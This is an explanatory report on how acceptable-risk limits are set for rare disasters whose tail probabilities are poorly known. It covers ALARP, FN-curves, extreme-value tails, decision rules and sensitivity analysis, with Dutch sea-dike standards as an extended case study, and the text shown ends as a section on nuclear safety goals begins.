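# Setting acceptable risk for rare disasters when the tail is poorly known, and testing the choice with sensitivity analysis

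## Acceptable risk, unknown tails and ways to test a policy

Acceptable risk is the chance of a given harm that people agree to live with in return for something they want, such as electricity or a house behind a dike. When a harm is common, past records help show how large the risk is and whether a policy reduces it. A road authority, for example, can count last year's deaths, put up a barrier and count again. This method doesn't work for rare disasters. A sea flood that drowns a province may have happened once in four centuries or not at all, so the engineer who chooses the height of the dike has to reason about water levels that no gauge has ever recorded. Regulators of nuclear plants and banks face the same difficulty, and so, more recently, do the people who write rules for advanced AI.

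Protective measures never reduce the chance of a disaster to zero, and specialists call the remaining risk the *residual risk*. A *risk threshold* is a stated limit on the probability of a harm of a given severity. A regulator or builder will not accept an activity or design that exceeds it.

The *exceedance probability* of a water level is the chance that the water rises above it within a year. The *return period* is the inverse of this probability, so a level with an exceedance probability of 1 in 100 is called the "100-year level". The name is misleading because floods above this level can occur less than 100 years apart. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one exceedance in 100 years is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The *tail* of a probability distribution covers the rare, extreme outcomes. In a *fat tail*, probabilities fall more slowly than exponentially, so extreme outcomes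 contribute heavily to any average.

In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, Helgeson (2018) uses "deep uncertainty" for cases in which decision-makers lack, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the available actions, their outcomes or the value of those outcomes. This report uses the term more narrowly, for cases in which the parties do not know, or cannot agree on, which models and probabilities are right.

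Rare disasters tend to drop out of planning when there is no explicit threshold for them. Pescaroli, McMillan and colleagues (2025), in *Definitions and taxonomy for High Impact Low Probability (HILP) and outlier events*, point out that such events often fall below the usual cut-off for action because they are unlikely and costly to prevent. In their example, Italian civil protection authorities plan for an eruption like that of Vesuvius in 1631, but not for one like that of 79 AD, which has a probability of 1%.

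### Where a limit comes from

The economic approach is to minimise expected total cost, which is the price of protection plus the average loss that remains. This means raising protection until the last increment costs as much as it saves. The calculation then produces the threshold, as it did when the mathematician David van Dantzig worked out heights for Dutch sea dikes in the 1950s. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) objected that cost-benefit balancing ignores ethical considerations and puts no upper bound on the risk that anyone may have to bear. A more practical worry for rare disasters is that any error in the probability directly affects the result.

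A regulator can instead fix a limit. HSE limits the risk of death to 1 in 1,000 a year for an individual worker and 1 in 10,000 a year for a member of the public. HSE concedes that these limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, for example, the actual rate in construction was 1 in 21,438, far below the worker limit.

Limits on each person's risk cannot distinguish deaths that occur a few at a time from a single catastrophe. Safety engineers show the difference with a frequency–number curve, or FN-curve, which plots how often accidents that kill N or more people occur for each number N, usually with logarithmic scales on both axes. HSE's criterion is one point on such a plot. It treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk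 ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements, and not from a theory of justice.

To extend the point to other death tolls, inspectors need a slope. *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, HSE's since-withdrawn guidance on major chemical sites, assumes a slope of −1. Frequency times N then stays at 0.01, so 10 deaths are tolerable at 1 in 1,000 a year and 500 deaths at 1 in 50,000. One death a century and a thousand deaths every hundred thousand years lie on the same line, so anyone who thinks the second is worse would want a steeper slope. At −2, the limit for 500 deaths would be 1 in 500,000 a year. Some regulators pair a collective limit with an individual one. For American rocket launches, *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects such figures, lists limits of 1 in 10,000 per launch for the public as a whole and 1 in a million for the person most at risk.

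HSE forbids some risks and regards others as trivial. In the wide band between them, the duty is to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator has to explain what more it could do and why it has not done it. Cost justifies leaving out a safety measure only if it is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a valve halves the yearly chance of a leak that would kill ten people, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and lasts 30 years. On average it prevents 10 × 0.0005 × 30 = 0.15 deaths. At £1.65 million per death, the 2008 figure in the guidance, the benefit is about £250,000. The guidance mentions ten as a suggested upper value for the ratio of cost to benefit. At that ratio, the operator must fit the valve unless it costs more than about £2.5 million.

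No law fixes that ratio, and in 2026 the principle is being challenged. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) argues that a culture of risk aversion has stretched ALARP too far in the nuclear industry. It compares a public dose target of 0.02 millisieverts for nuclear sites with the 2.6 millisieverts that an average person in Britain receives each year from all sources, and promises a statutory definition of "grossly disproportionate". The taskforce behind the reform would drop "grossly" and ask only what is proportionate, which is substantively the same test that the law firm Burges Salmon had submitted. At the end of September, Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

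American regulators propose to go further and abandon their version, "as low as reasonably achievable", while keeping the dose limits. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, explains that the limit sets the maximum exposure and the principle requires operators to reduce exposure below it. Without the principle, protection would depend on the limit alone. That may work for a radiation dose, which a badge can measure, but it is much less reassuring for the probability of an accident that has never happened, which has to be estimated.

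A fourth way to set limits is to compare a hazard with risks that people already accept. HSE treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million as "broadly acceptable" partly because the background risk of death, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100 a year, and partly because people use gas and electricity and travel by air at similar or higher risks. This comparison is sensible for hazards that kill people one at a time but not for shared disasters, because it considers only each person's own risk. In a country of 60 million, everyone could face the same yearly risk of 1 in a million from hazards that cause 60 separate deaths a year or from one event in a million years that kills the whole population.

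### How much the shape of the tail matters

Suppose that the sea at some gauge passes a marked level once a year on average. The usual model for how far it goes past the mark is the generalised Pareto distribution, because a theorem from the 1970s shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough mark come to follow it. It has a scale σ, here 0.3 m, and a shape ξ:

P(excess above y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), which becomes e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0.

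At zero the tail is exponential. A positive shape makes it fat, and a negative one gives it a hard ceiling, which for ξ = −0.1 lies at 0.3/0.1 = 3 m. Since there is one exceedance a year, the same expression gives the yearly frequency. Setting it equal to 1/T and solving gives the T-year level:

y(T) = (σ/ξ)(T^ξ − 1), or σ ln T when ξ = 0.

For ξ = +0.1 and T = 10,000, T^ξ is 2.512, so the level is 3 × (2.512 − 1) = 4.54 m. The same calculation gives the other levels.

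| Shape ξ | 100-year level | 10,000-year level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1.11 m | 1.81 m |
| 0 | 1.38 m | 2.76 m |
| +0.1 | 1.75 m | 4.54 m |

The three shapes differ by 64 cm at the 100-year level and by 2.73 m at the 10,000-year level, where the highest estimate would require a sea wall two and a half times as high as the lowest would.

If an engineer assumes the exponential tail and builds to 2.76 m, but the true shape is +0.1, the yearly frequency of overtopping is (1 + 0.1 × 2.763/0.3)^(−10) = 1.921^(−10), or about 1 in 680. Floods then come nearly 15 times as often as intended, an error larger than the factor of ten by which an ALARP calculation might favour safety. If the true shape is −0.1, the same wall is overtopped about once in 100 billion years, and much of the money spent on it was wasted.

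A century of data is too little to tell which of the table's three rows is right. It gives about 100 exceedances. The standard error of the usual estimate of ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√n, so with n = 100 and ξ near zero it is about 0.1. A 95% interval therefore extends about 0.2 either side of the estimate, which is wide enough to include all three rows. Narrowing it to 0.1 either side would take nearly 400 years of data.

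A century of records contains too few large floods to show which value of ξ is right. On average, the sea would pass 1.38 m about 0.2 times a century if ξ = −0.1, once if ξ = 0 and 2.3 times if ξ = +0.1. Chance can hide these differences, since even with the fat tail (ξ = +0.1) about a third of centuries would have no more than one such flood. Older records could help, but HSE warns that too long a period may include accidents that developed differently from the one in question. Coasts and storm tracks also change. The engineer therefore has to make a *distributional assumption*, which is a choice of shape, range or dependence for an uncertain quantity, without enough evidence to settle it.

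### Rules for choosing

Decision theorists have several rules for choosing an action. The function ℓ(a, s) gives the loss from taking action a when the world is in state s.

- Expected loss: minimise Σ p(s) ℓ(a, s), the average loss weighted by the probabilities p(s).
- Probability constraint: accept a only if P(loss above L) ≤ p, then take the cheapest action that passes.
- Minimax: minimise over a the largest value of ℓ(a, s) over all s.
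- Minimax regret: minimise over a the largest value over all s of ℓ(a, s) − ℓ(b, s), where b is the best action for that s.
- Satisfactory performance: choose the a for which ℓ(a, s) ≤ L in the largest share of scenarios.

The first rule needs a probability for every state, and the second needs at least the probability of the bad outcome. Minimax and minimax regret need only a list of states. The last rule underlies Robust Decision Making, a method from the RAND Corporation. Farber (2022) explains in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that the method runs a model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions to find where a plan does badly. A *robust policy*, in this sense, is one that performs acceptably over a stated set of parameter values, models or distributions.

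The rules can disagree about the same wall. Suppose that it costs €100 million per metre, that each overtopping does €10 billion of damage, and that the present value of all future losses is 25 times the expected yearly loss (a discount rate of 4%). Take three candidates, each built to the 10,000-year level under one of the three shapes. The middle wall costs €276.3 million. If ξ = +0.1, its expected flood damage adds 10,000 × 25/684 = €365.5 million, which makes about €642 million. The full set, in millions of euros:

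| Wall | ξ = −0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.81 m | 206 | 789 | 2,428 |
| 2.76 m | 276 | 301 | 642 |
| 4.54 m | 454 | 454 | 479 |

Minimax selects the wall with the lowest worst-case figure, which is the high wall at 479. Minimax regret selects the middle wall, whose largest shortfall from the best available wall is 163, against 248 for the high wall and 1,949 for the low one. Expected loss with equal weights on the three shapes also selects the middle wall (406 against 462 for the high one), but switches to the high wall once the fat tail gets slightly more than half the weight. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year on overtopping selects whichever wall matches the assumed shape. The satisfactory-performance rule selects the high wall if the ceiling is €500 million, because that wall passes in all three columns. If the ceiling is €450 million, the high wall fails in all three and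 the middle wall is selected because it passes in two.

Farber is drawn to a compromise called α-maxmin, which ranks options by a weighted average of their worst and best cases. In this example, the high wall ranks first if the worst case gets a weight above about 0.52. The method makes officials state openly how pessimistic they are, which is an advantage, but it doesn't help them decide which cases to consider.

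The minimax choice depends heavily on which states are listed. If an engineer who thinks fat tails are far-fetched removes the last column, minimax picks the middle wall too. Leaving a state off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, even though people often recommend minimax because it requires no probabilities. Giving every listed state equal weight is also a distributional assumption.

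### Testing the choice

*Sensitivity analysis* examines how a model's result, or the decision based on it, changes when inputs or assumptions change. The simplest kind changes one input at a time. For example, raising the scale by 10% increases the exponential 10,000-year level from 2.76 to 3.04 m, while changing the shape from 0 to +0.1 instead increases it to 4.54 m. This method takes little computation and is easy to interpret, but it tests only values near one starting point and misses cases in which changing two inputs together has a larger effect than changing either alone.

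*Global sensitivity analysis* varies all the inputs together over their ranges and divides the variation in the result among them. The standard measure is the first-order Sobol index, after the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y).

The index for an input X is found by averaging the result Y over all the other inputs at each value of X, then dividing the variance of those averages by the total variance of Y. Suppose Y is the 10,000-year level, the shape is equally likely to be −0.1, 0 or +0.1, and the scale is equally likely to be 0.27, 0.30 or 0.33 m, independently of the shape. The shape then has an index of 0.95 and the scale 0.05, and their interaction accounts for less than 0.01 of the total variance.

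Those figures depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If an analyst fixes the shape at zero and varies only the scale, the index for the scale will be exactly 1. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't test the most important assumption, that the shape is zero.

Varying σ and ξ also doesn't test the choice of the generalised Pareto distribution itself. To test that, analysts have to change the model's structure, for example by using another family of distributions, adding sea-level rise, or letting storms arrive in clusters instead of independently. Model structures have no natural range to sweep, so analysts usually compare a few rival models, which may not cover enough of the plausible alternatives.

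An analysis can also start from the decision and search for the assumption that would change it. Helgeson describes a stylised study by Brown and colleagues of the reservoirs that supply greater Boston. The modellers worked out which combinations of warming and changed rainfall would push the existing system below a 95% chance of fully meeting demand in any given year. The climate scientists then had to judge only how likely those combinations were, which requires much less of a climate forecast. Helgeson notes two drawbacks: the method puts slight and severe shortfalls in the same category, and the dividing line may suit a different policy badly.

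Suppose the authorities require overtopping of the sea wall to be rarer than 1 in 1,000 a year and have chosen the 2.76 m wall. The backward search solves (0.3/ξ)(1,000^ξ − 1) = 2.76, which gives ξ ≈ 0.08. The wall meets the requirement only if ξ is below this value.

Reports on models often confuse the sensitivity of the output with the sensitivity of the decision, which differ here. As ξ goes from −0.1 to 0.08, the frequency of overtopping rises about a hundred-million-fold, from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 1,000, and the decision stays the same. From 0.08 to 0.10, the frequency rises by less than half, but the wall no longer complies. A Sobol index measures the sensitivity of the output, but someone who has to sign off the wall needs to know the sensitivity of the decision. The decision changes at a value of ξ less than one standard error from zero.

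The same search changes the minimax regret choice in the cost table. The middle wall was the choice when the largest shape value considered was ξ = +0.1. A fourth column for ξ = +0.2, about the highest value that a century of data leaves open when the estimate is zero, raises the middle wall's worst-case cost to €1,625 million, compared with €691 million for the high wall. The middle wall's largest regret rises from €163 million to €934 million, and the high wall becomes the choice.

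## Dutch sea dikes: choosing a flood probability from a short record

On 1 February 1953 the North Sea broke through Dutch dikes in 67 places, in a surge far higher than any on record. The flood killed more than 1,800 people, covered over 150,000 hectares and caused 1.5 to 2 billion guilders in damage. Dutch engineers had long set dike heights at about a metre above the highest recorded flood (van den Brink, 2005, *Extreme winds and sea-surges in climate models*). After the disaster the government appointed a committee of engineers, the Delta Commission, to prevent another. In October 1953 the director of the Delft hydraulics laboratory asked the Mathematical Centre in Amsterdam how high the dikes should be, given what they cost and what a flood would destroy. Van Dantzig (1956) presented the Centre's answer to economists in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention*.

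### The cheapest height

The calculation begins with a straight line on a graph. In 1939 the engineer P. J. Wemelsfelder plotted how often high tides at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, had passed each height between 1888 and 1937. With the frequencies on a logarithmic scale, the points fell almost on a straight line, which is what an exponential tail looks like, and nothing in them pointed to a ceiling. The very highest floods, though, tended to be higher than the line predicted. The Mathematical Centre suspected a different type of storm and refitted the line to storms that had travelled within a narrow band of latitudes. With h in metres above the Dutch reference level and p the yearly exceedance probability, the new line was

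h = 2.03 − 0.75 log₁₀ p.

Every extra 75 cm of height makes an exceedance ten times rarer.

Van Dantzig simplified the flood itself even more. He considered a single polder, which is low-lying land inside a ring of dikes. If the sea stays at or below the dike height H, the polder loses nothing. If the sea rises above H, the polder loses everything in it, worth V. Let H₀ be the present height, p₀ the yearly chance that the sea passes it, and X = H − H₀ the amount by which to raise the dike. The exponential tail then gives

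p(H) = p₀ e^(−αX),

where α is the steepness of the line in natural logarithms (3.07 per metre for the line above). The expected loss is p(H)V a year. At an interest rate of δ per cent, a fund that pays one guilder a year for ever needs 100/δ guilders today, so the present value of all future losses is 100 p₀ V e^(−αX)/δ. Building costs I₀ to start and k for each metre. The total is

I₀ + kX + 100 p₀ V e^(−αX)/δ,

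and it is smallest where its derivative with respect to X is zero, that is, where k = 100 p₀ V α e^(−αX)/δ. Solving for X gives

X = (1/α) ln(100 p₀ V α / (δk)).

Substituting X into the tail formula gives the exceedance probability of the finished dike, δk/(100αV). This does not depend on the present danger p₀, which affects only how much to raise the dike. The height is also insensitive to V, the value of what lies behind the dike, because V enters through a logarithm and doubling it adds only (ln 2)/α, or 23 cm on the fitted line.

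Two things change over the centuries a dike is meant to last. Wealth behind it grows, by 1.5 to 2.5% a year on the estimate that van Dantzig used, against interest of 3.5 to 4.5%. Growth enlarges future losses while interest shrinks their present value, so the difference between the two rates, δ′ = δ − γ, takes the place of δ. Meanwhile the land subsides, the sea rises and the crown of the dike settles, which van Dantzig put at about 0.7 m a century in all. If the dike sinks η metres a century, the exceedance probability grows at a rate β = αη, and someone has to restore the lost height every T centuries. Summing the losses over one such period, and then over all later periods, gives X = (1/α) ln C, with

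C = [100 p₀ V α / ((δ′ − β)k)] × [1 − e^(−(δ′−β)T)] / [1 − e^(−δ′T)].

Time is in centuries, so a rate of 2% a year becomes 2. With van Dantzig's cautious constants, described below, and interest at 4%, the simple formula gives 1.83 m of extra height. Growth of 2% a year adds 27 cm, and sinking by a metre a century adds another 34 cm.

### The doubtful constants

Van Dantzig devoted a section of the paper to what he called the doubtful constants. More research would improve the estimates of some, such as the rate of sinking and the tail parameters p₀ and α. National accounts and building prices could supply others. He was much less hopeful about growth and interest over centuries. Without a stable unit of value, nobody can say what it means for the goods in a polder to be worth twice as much in 200 years. There is also no market interest rate for such a project. He found it hard to see why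 the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on the interest rate at one haphazardly chosen moment.

Better estimates would not arrive in time, so van Dantzig treated the problem as minimax and minimised the cost assuming the constants were as unfavourable as they could realistically be. That meant high values for p₀, V and the rate of sinking, and low values for k, α and δ′. Starting from dikes of 4.25 m, he got a height of 6.73 m. The constants as printed give 6.69 m, as Eijgenraam (2006) also found in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*. Van Dantzig thought it rather pessimistic to assume the worst of every constant at once, and wrote that several reasonable combinations pointed to about 6.00 m.

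He did not list those combinations, but his formula shows what each constant contributes. In the table, one constant changes at a time, starting from 6.69 m.

| Constant | Cautious value | Alternative | Change in height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of passing 4.25 m in a year (p₀) | 0.0038 | 0.0011 (fitted line) | −48 cm |
| Steepness of the tail (α), per metre | 2.6 | 3.07 (fitted line) | −26 cm |
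| Multiplier on material losses | 2 | 1 | −27 cm |
| Sinking per century | 1 m | 0.7 m | −12 cm |
| Interest minus growth | 2% | 1% | +31 cm |

The largest single change comes from p₀. If p₀ and α both take their values from the fitted line and everything else stays cautious, the height falls to 6.03 m, so doubt about the tail alone can account for the gap between 6.73 and 6.00 m. Van Dantzig said he wanted the lowest reasonable figure for interest minus growth and used 2%, but his own ranges allow 1% (3.5 minus 2.5). With that figure, shown in the last row, his worst case would have been about 7 m.

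The multiplier of 2 stands for human lives and everything else that has no price. Van Dantzig admitted that it had little support. For the 1953 flood, doubling the material loss means adding roughly a million guilders for each death, far more than any insurer or ministry would have accepted as a norm. A sum they would accept hardly changes the height, because the height depends on the logarithm of the loss, and he thought it made no sense to raise a dike by a centimetre on account of the people behind it. He also doubted that the average loss was the right thing to minimise, because it ignores how widely losses may vary, and a country does not face enough comparable disasters for them to average out. He concluded that the responsible authorities have to choose the multiplier, and that even the "best estimates" of the other constants are partly arbitrary, so some of the political decision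 "already hides itself behind the selection of these constants".

### From 6 metres to 1 in 10,000

The fitted line gives the probability for a height h as p = 10^((2.03 − h)/0.75). The exponent is −3.96 at 5 m and −5.29 at 6 m. The cautious constants give much higher probabilities for the same dikes.

| Height | Fitted line | Cautious constants |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 m | 1 in 9,100 | 1 in 1,850 |
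| 6.00 m | 1 in 196,000 | 1 in 24,900 |
| 6.73 m | 1 in 1.8 million | 1 in 166,000 |

In 1958 Dutch law adopted the lowest of these heights, setting the design level at Hook of Holland at 5.00 m. It set the permitted exceedance probability for Central Holland, the ring of dikes around much of Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, at 1 in 10,000 a year, which the Delta Commission expressed as 1% a century. On van Dantzig's line, that probability corresponds to 5.03 m.

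Eijgenraam's footnotes help explain why the legal standard was 5 m rather than van Dantzig's 6 m. Van Dantzig's final report, published in 1960, used slightly different constants and again arrived at 6 m, with a probability of 1 in 125,000. The Commission guessed that a dike would usually survive water somewhat above its design level, making floods 12.5 times rarer than exceedances. An exceedance probability of 1 in 10,000 then meant a flood probability of 1 in 125,000, so a 5 m dike would be as safe as van Dantzig had wanted the 6 m dike to be. Eijgenraam calls this one reason for the lower standard, and van Dantzig's calculation one of the arguments but not the most important. Van Dantzig was deeply disappointed and considered the legal level clearly far too low.

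The factor of 12.5 deserves at least as much suspicion as any of the doubtful constants listed. It concerns the strength of dikes, and the tide gauge record at Hook of Holland contains no information about that. A national study under way when Eijgenraam was writing had already found many weak spots in Dutch defences. In New Orleans in 2005, flood walls gave way under the pressure of the water long before it reached the top. If Dutch dikes failed as soon as the sea passed the design level, the probability of a flood behind a 5 m dike would be the 1 in 9,100 given in the table, and it would be higher if they failed earlier.

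### A century of tides and a 10,000-year flood

The Commission had about 70 years of readings and wanted to know about an event that occurs once in 10,000 years. Besides the exponential distribution, Van Dantzig tried two others. The lognormal fitted badly, and the Gumbel, which he fitted only to yearly maxima and so to far fewer data, did no better than the exponential. He also noted that his formula requires the line to be straight only over the metre or so just below the new dike height. If the real curve bends before that, one can use its local slope instead. This is mathematically correct, but no gauge had ever recorded water at those heights, so the slope there also had to be extrapolated.

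Van den Brink, working at the Dutch meteorological institute KNMI, measured how far such an extrapolation can go wrong. He used a simplified climate model to generate 5,336 years of weather under the conditions of 1960–1989, and a short formula to convert the North Sea winds into surges at Delfzijl, a port in the north-east. A surge is the part of the water level that the weather adds to the tide. He then split the simulation into 46 records of 116 years, about the length of the real one, and fitted the generalised extreme value distribution to each as if it were the only record available. This distribution describes yearly maxima and has the same shape parameter ξ as the generalised Pareto tail of the previous section.

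The 46 estimates of the 10,000-year surge ran from 4.5 to 17 m, with a median of 8.5 m. The climate was the same in every record, so the whole spread comes from which 116 years each one covers. The full simulation had a slightly fat tail (ξ of about +0.09). In 70% of the short records, a standard test could not rule out ξ = 0, and an analyst who therefore adopted the simpler tail would have set the level too low in most of those cases. Estimating the level to within 10% took about 1,000 years of data. The choice of formula seems to matter much less than which years the record covers. The extrapolation methods that Dutch statisticians had tried on the real Delfzijl record differed by no more than 10%, whereas estimates from the simulated records differed by up to 200%.

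The 8.5 m figure is not a forecast for Delfzijl, where the actual 118-year record gives 5.8 m. The model's grid points are about 500 km apart and its storms pass too far south, so van den Brink took the "North Sea" wind from a grid point in eastern France. The model also overestimated strong winds. These faults affect the estimated level much more than they affect the conclusion about short records, which depends mainly on the shape of the tail and the length of the record.

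Archived seasonal forecasts provided a better source of artificial weather. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs its model months ahead many times, from slightly different starting points. Beyond the first weeks, these runs no longer predict the actual weather, but each is still a season that could plausibly have happened. In *Improving 10⁴-year surge level estimates* (2004), van den Brink, Können and colleagues combined such runs into 1,569 years of weather and calculated the surges at Hook of Holland. They estimated the 10,000-year surge at 3.96 m, close to the 3.78 m estimated from 117 years of measurements, and the 95% interval narrowed from 3.52 m to 0.84 m.

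That interval assumes that one curve describes all storms, but the highest floods may come from storms of another kind, as was suspected in 1953. The evidence for such storms is mixed. When van den Brink's simplified model was run with doubled carbon dioxide, it produced a few winds rarer than once in 250 years that were stronger than the rest of the curve would predict. He later found such "superstorms" in a more sophisticated climate model as well. The forecast archive shows no sign of them up to return periods of about 1,000 years. In *Uncertainties in extreme surge level estimates from observational records* (2005), van den Brink, Können and Opsteegh concluded that a hundred-year record can never exclude them, so a 10,000-year wind speed estimated from such a record is always a lower limit.

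KNMI has since used the European Centre's enlarged archive to compare tail models. De Valk and van den Brink (2023), in *Comparison of tail models and data for extreme value analysis*, used about 5,800 simulated years for each of 21 stations between northern France and Denmark. They fitted five families of tail and checked how well each predicted the extremes of 78-year pieces of the simulation. The two rigid families, the exponential and the one-parameter Weibull, showed clear biases along the coast as a whole. The generalised Weibull, a more flexible relative of both, did best overall, especially when there were only 78 years to fit. From Flanders to about Hook of Holland, though, the exponential gave much the same levels as the flexible tails. Van Dantzig chose the exponential for Hook of Holland, and his choice has therefore held up fairly well there. Farther north, the exponential gives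 levels that are too high compared with the flexible families.

Estimates of the level have changed more than estimates of the shape. The 10,000-year water level at Hook of Holland was 5.03 m on van Dantzig's line, 4.75 m in a 1993 study, 4.66 m in a 2012 study, and 4.26 m in the simulations. On van Dantzig's line, the sea passes 4.26 m about once in 940 years. The simulated levels had not yet been corrected for the models' coarse resolution, and at most stations simulated yearly maxima are considerably lower than measured ones, so the falling estimates don't establish that the sea is safer than people feared.

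De Valk and van den Brink (2025), in *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data*, estimate the general level and scale of high water from tide gauges, for which a century of data is enough, and take only the shape of the tail from some 8,000 simulated years. If the model makes every storm 10% too weak, the gauge data correct the error. The earlier study of 1993, long the standard for Dutch dike design, had a 95% interval of 3.1 to 6.9 m for the 10,000-year level at Hook of Holland, and its estimate of the shape depended heavily on the single flood of 1953. The new analysis gives a flood that high a yearly probability of 0.0011, or a 14% chance of at least one in the 132-year record, so the 1953 flood was unlikely but consistent with the estimated curve.

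For the 10-million-year level, the combined method cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 2.4 on average compared with fitting the same tail to measurements alone. Sample size alone would allow a factor of about 7.6. The difference is mostly an allowance for error in the simulated shape, which de Valk and van den Brink admit is crude because they derived it from the disagreement between two weather models. A fault shared by both models would not show up in that disagreement. The method therefore depends on whether the models produce the right kinds of storm, rather than on whether a century is typical. More computing can help make up for a short record, but it does not make it easier to tell whether the simulated storms are right.

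### Which uncertainty matters most

The table above changes van Dantzig's constants one at a time, but they interact. Changing the two tail constants separately lowers the dike by 48 and 26 cm, a total of 74 cm, but changing them together lowers it by 66 cm. Oddo, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Uncertainties in Sea-Level Rise and Storm Surge Projections*, therefore ran a global sensitivity analysis on his model. They gave the uncertain parameters distributions instead of single values, and replaced his steady sinking and his exponential line with newer models of sea-level rise and storm surge. They also considered several objectives together, because minimising the average total cost alone can produce short-sighted choices.

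The storm surge parameters (van Dantzig's p₀ and α) had the greatest effect on the results. They mattered more than sea-level rise (η), even though published upper bounds on the rise by 2100 differ by more than a metre. The analysis also showed interactions that varying one parameter at a time would have missed.

A parallel study of New Orleans, *Deep Uncertainty Surrounding Coastal Flood Risk Projections* (Wong and Keller, 2017), found that the shape parameter of the surge distribution was the main source of variation in flood probability, ahead of the Antarctic ice sheet. Wong and Keller built 18 scenarios from three paths of greenhouse gas emissions, three assumptions about rapid ice loss in Antarctica, and surges that either stay as they are or grow with the sea level. For each scenario, they drew 12,586 sets of parameters and calculated Sobol indices for the average yearly chance, between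 2015 and 2065, that water would overtop a levee ring about 4.9 m high.

The tide gauge that Wong and Keller used has only 36 full years of data, so their method left the shape parameter a very wide range. A longer record would reduce its share of the uncertainty. The finding is useful to a flood agency because it shows that better knowledge of surges would narrow the estimate of the risk more than better knowledge of the ice sheet would, at least until 2065.

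### Holding the loss steady instead of the probability

Eijgenraam, at the Dutch government's economic research bureau CPB, found a fault in van Dantzig's model that more data could not fix. Van Dantzig assumed that each later round of work would restore the dike to the same exceedance probability, and he accounted for all future growth in wealth in the first heightening. But if the polder is four times as rich in 70 years, the same probability will mean four times the expected loss, while another metre of dike will cost the same as before. It would then be worth building higher than van Dantzig's rule allows.

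The aim is to control the expected yearly loss, S = pV, which rises at a combined rate of αη + γ as the dike sinks and the polder grows richer. Raising the dike becomes worthwhile when S reaches a ceiling, where the work would reduce the expected yearly loss by as much as a year's interest on its cost. The work lowers S to a floor, from which it starts to rise again. If costs and growth rates stay constant, so do the ceiling and the floor.

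With van Dantzig's cautious constants for Central Holland, each regular heightening is 129 cm and costs 61.7 + 0.42 × 129 = 116 million guilders, on which interest at 4% is 4.6 million a year. The goods at risk are worth 20 billion. Heightening the dikes when the exceedance probability is 1 in 4,150 lowers it to 1 in 120,000 and reduces the expected loss from 4.8 million a year to about 0.2 million. The saving matches the interest, so 1 in 4,150 was the highest probability worth tolerating in 1953. The dikes that year stood at 1 in 263 and needed to be raised 236 cm at once. The next heightening comes 73 years later. Wealth has by then grown 4.3-fold, which lowers the highest tolerable probability to 1 in 17,900.

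The constants turned out very different from van Dantzig's assumptions. Over the following 50 years the Dutch economy grew by about 3.8% a year instead of 2%, and the sea at Hook of Holland rose by about 22 cm a century, compared with the metre of relative sinking in his cautious case. The two errors nearly cancelled, so the expected loss grew by 4.4% a year instead of 4.6%, and the best first heightening under Eijgenraam's formula is 233 cm instead of 236 cm. Van Dantzig's own formula would have done less well, giving about 307 cm, because the interest rate minus the growth rate falls to 0.2%.

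As wealth grows, a fixed legal flood probability looks less adequate every year. With the growth that actually occurred, the middle of Eijgenraam's optimal range for 1953 was an exceedance probability of 1 in 14,350, fairly close to the legal 1 in 10,000. Holding the expected loss constant while wealth grew at 3.8% a year for 50 years would have required roughly 1 in 96,000 by 2003, but the legal standard was still 1 in 10,000. These figures assume an exponential tail and 1950s building costs, and Eijgenraam asked for a new calculation with current data before anyone set a new standard. The optimum also remains sensitive to the discount rate, which had bothered van Dantzig. Raising the rate from 4% to 7% changes an optimal flood probability of 1 in 3,500 to about 1 in 2,000.

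### The standards since 2017

Eijgenraam criticised the earlier limits on the annual probability that water would exceed a dike's design level. These ranged from 1 in 50 for small areas along the Meuse to 1 in 10,000 for Central Holland. The standards in force since 2017 limit the probability of flooding instead. Engineers can no longer assume that a dike holds until the water exceeds its design level, and must estimate the chance that it fails in any way, at any water level. De Valk and van den Brink wrote in 2025 that the rules require coastal flooding to be rarer than once in 5,000 years in some places and once in a million years in others.

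This removes the guess about the factor of 12.5, but it requires estimates much further into the tail. Waves can cause a flood when the water is still below the top of the dike, and the calculation must also allow for other uncertainties. For the strictest standard, engineers therefore need water levels with return periods of at least 10 million years, while the longest Dutch tide records cover about 140 years. In 2023 the official levels were still extrapolated from measurements alone, using assumptions that KNMI considered a possible source of bias. KNMI was working with the research institute Deltares on replacements that use simulated weather.

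The replacements are less reliable in the north because the flow models underestimate the highest surges in the shallow Wadden Sea, including the coast around Delfzijl. The error grows with the height of the surge. De Valk and van den Brink suspect that the models leave out something that happens there only in severe storms, such as the interaction of waves and currents or a change in the seabed. As of May 2025, they had not found the cause.

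## Nuclear power: numerical safety goals and the Fukushima tsunami

Unlike dike engineers, who have tide-gauge records, the people who licensed the first commercial reactors had no record of large accidents to extrapolate from. They listed the severe accidents they considered credible, checked under pessimistic assumptions that the plant could survive each one, and required several independent barriers between the fuel and the public in case they were wrong. Engineers call this layering "defence in depth". According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), nobody quantified the residual risk that regulators were accepting.

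### From Farmer's line to a fraction of ordinary risk

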